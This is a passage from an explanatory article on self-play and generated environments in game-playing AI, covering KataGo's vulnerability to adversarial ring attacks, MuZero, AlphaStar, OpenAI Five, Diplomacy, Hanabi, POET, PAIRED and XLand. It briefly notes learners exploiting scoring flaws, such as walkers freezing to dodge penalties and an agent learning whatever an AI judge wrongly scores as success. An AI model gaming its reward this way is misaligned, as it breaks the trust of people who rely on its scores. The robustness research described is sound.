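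The evidence for a narrow top comes mostly from small games. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 players by varying how far a search program looked ahead, and measured which beat which. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the other real games they tested had the expected shape, but their Go board had only 3 by 3 points. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) later examined three cases that the earlier researchers had counted as fitting the pattern, including a collection of StarCraft II programs. In these cases, the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in games such as Hex.

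If this picture is right, it explains when plain self-play is enough. A learner has to train against enough different opponents to cover the cycles at its own level. In Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments, learners with only a few opponents kept cycling through strategies, while those with more than a critical number nearly always reached the best ones. Near the top there are fewer cycles to cover, so one opponent may be enough. Tree search probably helped self-play work for AlphaGo Zero, because looking ahead rules out many of the weak strategies in the wide middle.

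### How weak players can beat superhuman programs

On this account, a program that beats every professional should rarely lose to a player who loses to amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, Wu's Go program. KataGo had trained in an environment with all five properties, by then for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

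"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The training method was close to AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

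The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned very little. Self-play avoids this problem, but here the researchers had to solve it by hand. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version or a longer search whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the territory KataGo controlled. Human players would call those stones dead and give KataGo an easy win. KataGo passed as though the game were settled, the adversary passed too, and under Tromp-Taylor scoring the territory around the scattered stones did not count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo had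 trained under these same rules, so the result is more than a technicality.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and trained a second adversary against the patched version. The second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of its own stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger in time and loses the whole ring.

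The second adversary won all 1,048 of its test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 72% against an unpatched KataGo running 10 million simulations per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

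But the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats strong human players. This is the same kind of cycle as in the table above, where C beats A. It is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every strategy on one level beats every strategy on the levels below. Three players who beat one another in a cycle would have to share a level, which would put KataGo on the same level as an amateur. The attacks don't contradict Czarnecki and colleagues' looser version, in which groups of strategies outperform other groups but individual upsets remain possible.

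The mathematical guarantees for self-play also still hold, because they cover only idealised versions of it. A real program gets good at positions that come up in its own games. KataGo's copies presumably had little reason to build these rings, so KataGo had little practice defending them.

### Attempts at a defence

A beginner can learn to avoid the ring attack after a short explanation, so it seemed reasonable to expect the same of KataGo. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a version released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search.

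The defence didn't hold when the adversary could train again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried a more thorough defence of their own. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. These were the main results, where 64 simulations per move are already enough for superhuman play:

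| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Long ring with many exposed stones | 81% | 512 |

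A new attack, the gift attack, gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo predicts that it will capture one back, but the rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and a longer search helped against some new ones. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the website, the attack in the last row of the table won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 simulations. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. To a person, the new rings look like minor variations on the old one and are no harder to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings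 in general.

Go programs apparently still have this weakness. Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is Ke's own account from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), not the result of an official match.

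KataGo has a clear advantage over people in normal play. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start in three games against it in July 2026. He lost the first game and won the other two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). If Ke is right, playing strangely instead of well shifts the handicap by about eleven stones, from a head start the person needs to one they can give KataGo.

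Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and this might make it bad at judging large rings. They trained a Go program of professional strength that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

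That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style may never explore certain positions, and may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in nearly all its own games but fails on rings. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly. Both programs also learned from the results of their own tree search, which could have contributed. A good test would be to train a similar network against a wide range of opponents and see whether ring attacks still beat it.

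## What happened in games that lacked one of these properties?

Researchers have since tried self-play in many games that lack one or more of the five properties. What they had to add in each game suggests what the missing property had been contributing, but only roughly, because most of these games differ from Go in several ways at once.

### When the program doesn't know the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, replaced all of these with predictions, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

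- s(0) = h(observations) turns what the program has seen so far, such as the latest board positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- r(k), s(k) = g(s(k−1), a(k)) takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- p(k), v(k) = f(s(k)) gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

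To look three moves ahead, the search runs g three times and then applies f to the result, without ever using the board position those moves would produce.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has really played, feeds the next five moves into g one after another, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The loss is

l = Σ [ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(z, v) + ℓ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖², summed over the steps k = 0 to 5

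where each ℓ measures the error in one prediction. The targets are the real reward u, the later result z, and the search's move probabilities π. Nothing in this formula requires the hidden state to describe the board, so the network can ignore any detail that affects neither the result nor the choice of move. This makes prediction errors less of a problem than they would be for a program that had to predict every position exactly.

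MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its predictions remained reliable in Go even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. It also set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. Longer searches helped much less on Atari, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its predictions were less accurate in those games.

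MuZero went without the rules only during its search. In the real game, it still received the list of legal moves, the position after each move it played, and the result. It also trained on 20 billion frames of real play for each Atari game, or more than ten years at normal speed. A version that reused its old games needed only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, but its median score was roughly a third as high. MuZero's method could therefore help in a field where nobody can write a simulator, provided the learner can easily practise on the real task and get a score each time.

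### When players can't see everything

MuZero doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker, because a search like AlphaZero's requires perfect information. But the minimax theorem still applies to such games if they are two-player and zero-sum, so they have a best strategy for self-play to aim for.

Stratego is a good test because each player arranges an army in secret and has to deduce what the opponent's pieces are. DeepNash, a program trained by self-play, ranked third among players on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer says that before DeepNash he had never heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player.

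StarCraft II combines hidden information with a vast choice of actions. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and fight with armies in real time, and each sees enemy units only when their own units are nearby. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game took thousands of actions.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play struggles to discover new strategies in StarCraft. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to put up the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft, and fly them well. Building aircraft and using them badly loses games, so training pushes the program back to ground units. A game between random players can still have a winner, but almost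 nothing in it resembles a good strategy.

AlphaStar got its strategies from people. It first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, all by the top 22% of players. When it then trained against other programs, it received a penalty for drifting away from the imitation network's choices. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed:

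| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then training against other programs | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

For comparison, a program that never acts scored 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418. Without human data, AlphaStar was therefore weaker than an opponent made for beginners. Starting from human games wasn't enough either, since most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human play throughout training. These small experiments used one map and one of the game's three races. They show only that self-play failed with that amount of training, and a much longer run might have done better.

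StarCraft also has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so AlphaStar trained in a "league" of almost 900 current and past players. Its main programs played 35% of their games against current versions and at least half against past ones. Past opponents that beat them more often were chosen more often, with each weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the main program's chance of winning and p is a constant. Other programs, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole.

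In the small experiments, plain self-play that started from imitating human play was rated 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 for training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But it lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions, and its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiters raised the main program's rating to 1,824. After 44 days of league training, the full AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the version that only imitated people was rated above 84%.

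A recent result suggests that programs can sometimes master real-time games with hidden information without human data or a league. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program on Generals.io, a much simpler strategy game, using plain self-play and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator can produce more than 40 million frames per second on one processor, which let the program play a very large number of games.

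### Replacing human games with a hand-made score

OpenAI took a different approach to Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. Its program, OpenAI Five, learned almost entirely by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It used human games only to vary which items the heroes bought during training. Dota 2 also hides most of the map, and each game takes about 20,000 steps, which makes delayed rewards a much bigger problem than in Go.

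Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the team made the reward more informative. They wrote a table of rewards for things that experienced players consider good or bad:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
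| A hero dying | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

The program then subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum. It also reduced every reward by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the reward for winning. Without this reduction, the late game would have dominated training because heroes grow so strong by then.

OpenAI also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided what to buy and which abilities to improve. So OpenAI still supplied plenty of human knowledge, but as rules and rewards instead of recorded games.

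The rest came from computation. Every two seconds, OpenAI Five learned from about 2 million frames, or more than 18 hours of play. It trained for 180 days spread over ten months, 25 times as long as AlphaGo, and its network was 20 times larger. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run with a reward based only on winning or losing. It reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A gap of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so this run easily beat the hand-written program. It learned much more slowly, though, than a run with the full reward table. The table may have saved computation without being necessary, but nobody tested this at full scale.

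### More than two players

Dota 2 has ten heroes, but teammates share what they see and want the same result, so each team is effectively one player. Diplomacy really does have more than two sides. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All of them write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to one another. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is

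score(i) = C(i)² / Σ C(j)²

where C is the number of centres a player holds. The scores always add up to 100%, but two players can both gain by attacking a third, so they have some interests in common.

Earlier Diplomacy programs relied on human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program on more than 150,000 human games before using self-play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games or hand-made rewards.

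DORA is trained much like AlphaZero but with a different kind of search, because tree search doesn't work properly when all players move at once. A network suggests sets of orders for each player, and the search looks one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The network then learns from that equilibrium.

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders, so the network could easily miss the best one. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two Austrian moves could dislodge a crucial French unit, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes a good set of orders, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the change if it helps. In a two-player version of the game, this raised the program's rating from 927 to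 1,023, while trying completely random orders raised it only to 956.

The two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, keeps the map and the vast choice of orders but is zero-sum. DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. It was clearly superhuman in ordinary play, so the vast choice of orders didn't prevent self-play from working. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games, so DORA had weaknesses like KataGo's.

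With seven players, the results depended on who the other six were. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another, so that equal skill would earn 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games:

| Lone program | Six copies of | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
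| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played well among copies of itself but badly among players trained on human games. It even played badly among agents from a second run of the same training that differed only in its random start.

Suppose two allies want to capture a province, which takes one unit to attack and another to support it. Either ally could attack, and both plans are equally good, but the allies fail if both attack or both support. Copies of one program learn the same plan, so training them together doesn't reveal that the choice was arbitrary. A program from another training run may have learned the other plan, in which case the two fail together. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem guarantees that a player with the best strategy can't be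 hurt by an opponent that learned a different one.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that no amount of computation would solve this, because self-play might find any of a huge number of conventions and people use only a few of them. Starting self-play from human games helps, but the program still drifts away from human conventions as it trains.

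Their solution keeps the program tied to human play. After a long calculation, the probability of an action a is proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it, as predicted by a network trained on human games. Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets how strongly the program sticks to human habits. For example, suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B's expected score is higher by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it chooses B 94% of the time.

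The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ, including high ones, and uses a low value itself. It therefore predicts humanlike play from the other players and looks for strong replies. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus earned the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

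### Games of pure cooperation

Private conventions are an even bigger problem when all the players are on the same team. In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they give one another limited hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Two copies of a program might learn that a hint about blue cards means "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). This convention works between the copies, but a person would take the hint to be about blue cards.

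*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 separate self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi. Different runs settled on different codes, and players with different codes failed when paired. A program's score with its own copies is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with anyone else.

The problem isn't limited to secret codes. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn points by serving soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that programs trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than programs trained to work with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Sometimes the person has a preference that self-play partners lack.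 In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), self-play partners make only onion soup because it is quicker, so a program trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who prefers tomato.

Researchers have made some progress without human data by stopping programs from relying on one partner's habits. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) randomly relabels Hanabi's interchangeable colours for each partner during training, so a code that gives blue a special meaning no longer works. The resulting program did significantly better with people than a leading self-play program. Another method trains a program with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one Overcooked kitchen, people scored slightly higher with such a program than with an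 expert human partner, although the statistical evidence was thin (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners and improved on earlier methods in tests with 73 people.

These games are small enough that varied training can cover much of what a person might do. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that such methods had not yet competed with humans in large cooperative games, which have far more conventions.

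### What computation could replace

Computation made up for most of the missing properties. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves by playing more real games, DeepNash coped with hidden information, and DORA found good moves among more than 10^20 in two-player Diplomacy. When random play taught a program too little, designers gave it human games in StarCraft and hand-made rewards in Dota 2. Both were probably at least partly shortcuts. The Dota run without special rewards and the Generals.io program suggest that enough play can sometimes replace them when games are easy to simulate, though nobody has shown this for StarCraft.

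Human data played a different role in seven-player Diplomacy and the cooperative games, where programs learned from it how their partners would behave. A program can't learn from more self-play which of several equally good conventions people use. This limit matters only when a program has to work with people or separately trained systems rather than copies of itself.

All of these games still had an automatic score and could easily be played millions of times. MuZero needed both properties to learn its predictions, and OpenAI Five relied on them more than AlphaGo Zero did. None of the experiments tested self-play without them.

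## Can a learner invent new worlds as well as new opponents?

People chose the game in every example so far. Self-play gave AlphaZero's chess network stronger opponents, but the network saw only chess. Other researchers have tried to generate the environment itself, so that a learner meets new obstacles, mazes or goals as it improves. How much such a system does for itself depends on who decides which worlds are possible and whether the learner has succeeded in them.

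### Obstacle courses that grow with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started with flat ground and a simulated two-legged walker, controlled by a small neural network with random weights. Their program, POET, then produced harder courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and trained a separate walker for each. It repeats three steps:

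1. It creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones, for example by widening the gaps. It only does this to courses whose walker already scores at least 200.
2. It trains each walker on its own course. It tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and shifts the weights towards the versions that did better.
3. It tests walkers on one another's courses. If an outsider does better than a course's own walker, the outsider replaces it.

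A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using a lot of force, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET keeps a new course only if the walker that the course inherits scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score suggests the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher one suggests it's too easy. POET also gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones, and drops the oldest when it has too many.

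To test whether this curriculum mattered, the researchers trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A beginner is very unlikely to finish a hard course by chance, so it has almost no successes to learn from. POET avoids this problem by starting with courses that a beginner can finish.

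In another test, a walker started on flat ground and trained on terrain that changed in small steps towards one of POET's courses. The test used as much computation as POET had used to reach that course. This approach often worked for the least difficult group of courses but failed on the harder ones.

POET seems to have needed to swap walkers between courses to solve the hardest ones. When the researchers turned the swaps off, it no longer solved any courses in the hardest group. In one run with swaps, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this walker back to flat ground, it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. A person planning a curriculum probably wouldn't have thought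 of using stumps to teach walking on flat ground.

The comparison favours POET, because every target was a course POET had already solved. It doesn't show that POET could master a course someone else picked, and Wang, Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee this. People also chose the types of obstacle, set a maximum size for each, wrote the scoring formula and designed the walker's body, which limits how wide a gap it can jump. The researchers note that POET could eventually "max out" the difficulty.

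### Mazes that maximise regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points were a human guess about what a walker can learn from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that adjusts the difficulty without such limits. People supply an environment with some settings left open, such as a grid where the walls, the start and the goal could go anywhere. A neural network, which I will call the builder, fills in those settings.

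The builder needs a reward of its own, and the obvious choices fail. Walls placed at random rarely form anything like a maze. A builder that earns reward whenever the learner does badly will simply wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent in the same mazes and rewards the builder for regret:

regret(θ) = U(second agent, θ) − U(learner, θ)

Here θ stands for the settings of the maze, and U is an agent's score in it. Strictly speaking, regret is the gap between the learner's score and the best possible score, so the second agent's score is only an estimate of the best possible one. Three mazes show how this changes what the builder gains:

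| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret | Reward for a purely hostile builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

A purely hostile builder, rewarded with the negative of the learner's score, does best with an impossible maze. If the reward is regret instead, the builder gains only from mazes that the second agent handles better than the learner. It gets nothing for an impossible maze, which neither agent can solve, or for an easy one, which both can.

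Among those mazes, the easiest have the highest regret. Agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, so the second agent might get 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the learner fails in both, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the learner masters the short maze, the regret there drops to zero and the builder has to find a harder one.

The builder and the second agent train to raise regret, while the learner trains to lower it. PAIRED thus turns a single-player maze into a zero-sum game between two teams, and being zero-sum is one of the properties that made Go suitable for self-play. Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible if training settles into an equilibrium where the builder and the second agent make their best joint reply. As with self-play, training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

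The researchers then tested the learners in two mazes designed by people, Labyrinth and Maze. Learners trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Learners trained with a hostile builder solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained on random layouts solved neither. PAIRED was clearly better, but its learners still failed most of the time, even though the test mazes were made of the same walls and floor as the training mazes.

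This method can overlook mazes that are hard but solvable, because the second agent may fail in them too. Regret is then zero, and the builder has no more reason to use such a maze than an impossible one. Later methods often replace the builder with a store of levels that had high estimated regret, which, according to *SPADE* (2026), gives comparable curricula with less computation. These methods still depend on estimating regret, and Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates fail to identify challenging levels and do worse in larger environments. Their own estimate, combined with a builder that gets more frequent feedback, consistently beat existing methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels that the learner solves some of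 the time but hasn't mastered.

### XLand: new goals as well as new layouts

PAIRED's mazes all have the same goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the goal as well as the world. Their simulator, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds from a set of tiles and fills them with coloured objects and up to three players.

Goals in XLand are built from a set of about 200 simple statements, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". A goal can join up to three statements with "and", and can offer up to three such combinations as alternatives. This gives more than 10^37 two-player games, each playable in more than 10^16 layouts of a world of 9 by 9 tiles. In hide and seek, for instance, the seeker scores while it can see the hider, and the hider scores while the seeker can't see it. The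 simulator can check every statement exactly, so scoring is as reliable as in Go.

Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the learner anything. Before using a task, the system had both the learner and a player making random moves attempt it ten times. It kept the task only if the learner rarely scored high but usually outscored the random player, and the random player did badly. It adjusted the thresholds for these criteria during training. Without this selection, the learner's performance on its weaker tasks was about 65% lower.

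Early in training, the learner also used an unusual kind of self-play in which it earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged it to keep changing things instead of standing still once it had found a reward.

After five generations of training, the final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, since a single rewarded moment in a two-minute game was enough. Its scores on tasks written by people are more informative. It averaged 585 out of 900 points, at least 65% of the best possible score, on tasks that included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had trained on.

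*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes XLand's successor, which also varies the rules of the world. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them both with a purple cube. The system can hide some rules, so the agent, AdA, has to discover them by experiment. AdA gets several attempts at each task and can remember the earlier ones, but its weights don't change during a test.

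The new version of XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks, and AdA trained on a selection from 25 billion of them. Choosing tasks by estimated regret worked better than a version of the earlier selection test, and both worked much better than choosing at random. On 30 new tasks written by people, AdA's scores improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players' scores did. Training took 100 billion steps, which would be at least a century of play at normal speed, so AdA relied on fast simulated practice as much as AlphaZero did.

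AdA's results show how much the choice of building blocks still mattered. It couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so a huge number of combinations doesn't guarantee that the learner will meet every kind of problem. Larger networks also helped less when the training worlds were simple, even with the same number of tasks.

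### Worlds written by a language model

A language model can describe tasks that nobody listed in advance. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used one to write new environments, including the reward, as code. In principle, code can describe any world that a computer can simulate.

With so much freedom, a system could endlessly produce tasks that are new and learnable but pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. An earlier paper, *OMNI* (2023), argues that what makes a task interesting is hard to define, let alone measure. It therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since the model was trained on text that reflects what people find interesting.

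OMNI-EPIC gives a language model examples of tasks that its agents have learned or failed, and asks for a new one. The model describes the task in words, then writes code for the world, the reward and a test of success. OMNI-EPIC compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, it trains an agent on the task with reinforcement learning. If the agent fails, the model can change the world or the reward before another attempt.

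In one of five short runs, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. After agents learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross. When an agent failed on an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

A longer run produced 200 varied tasks without training any agents, on the assumption that they would succeed every time. It shows that a language model can keep writing different environments, which is much easier than producing a sequence a learner can follow. The runs with training used a separate specialised agent for each task, so they didn't test whether learning the tasks builds general skill.

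Scoring was less reliable than in XLand. When 50 people judged whether agents had succeeded, they agreed with the automatic test only 72.7% of the time. The test doesn't affect an agent's reward, but it determines which tasks count as learned. The model builds later tasks on those, so a mistake can lead it to build on a task the agent hasn't learned.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games, relies more directly on a language model's judgement. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes first steps towards self-improvement in which Gemini, Google's language model, suggests a task that looks achievable from the current situation and scores the agent's attempt, and the agent then trains on the scored attempts. A general judge is useful because most games have no built-in way to check whether an arbitrary instruction has been followed, but the agent may learn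 to do whatever Gemini wrongly scores as success.

Google DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a model that turns a text prompt into a world an agent can move around in. Genie 3 predicts what the agent will see after each action, without hand-written rules for the world. MuZero also predicted the results of its moves, but it could compare its predictions with the real game, while an invented world has no original to compare it with. If the agent can walk through a wall in an invented world, it may learn a habit that fails elsewhere.

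*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) therefore treats generated worlds and worlds written in code as complementary, because generated worlds offer more variety and coded ones are easier to check. Several systems from 2026 rely at least partly on code. *Agent-World* (2026) collects databases and software tools from the web, builds tasks around them, and checks the results by running code. It then looks for the agent's weaknesses and creates more tasks that target them. *SPADE* generates whole environments and uses hints to estimate regret. Both apply the ideas behind PAIRED and XLand to much more varied tasks, although Agent-World's raw material still comes from people.

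### Has any system become open-ended?

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and interesting, as biological evolution and human technology have done. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition precise enough to test. Suppose a system produces a series of things, such as designs or game-playing programs, and an observer tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

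- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A series is novel if something harder to predict always lies ahead, and learnable if studying more of it always helps an observer predict what comes next. Television static is not novel because an observer soon knows everything there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static is always new, but it is not learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

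Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it, and a far more knowledgeable being might find nothing new in it.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended from a human observer's perspective because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and experts played better after studying them. But it did so inside a single game, whose rules kept the search manageable. People could appreciate its discoveries largely because people had invented the game.

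AdA had a far larger space of tasks to explore, but it was open-ended only for a while, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. It can't have run out of tasks, since there were 10^40 of them, more than any computer could work through. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network.

None of these systems has met the definition indefinitely, and none has done without limits or materials that came from people:

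| System | What limits the possible worlds | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle types and maximum sizes chosen by people | A formula written by people |
| PAIRED | A grid with walls, a start and a goal | A rule written by people |
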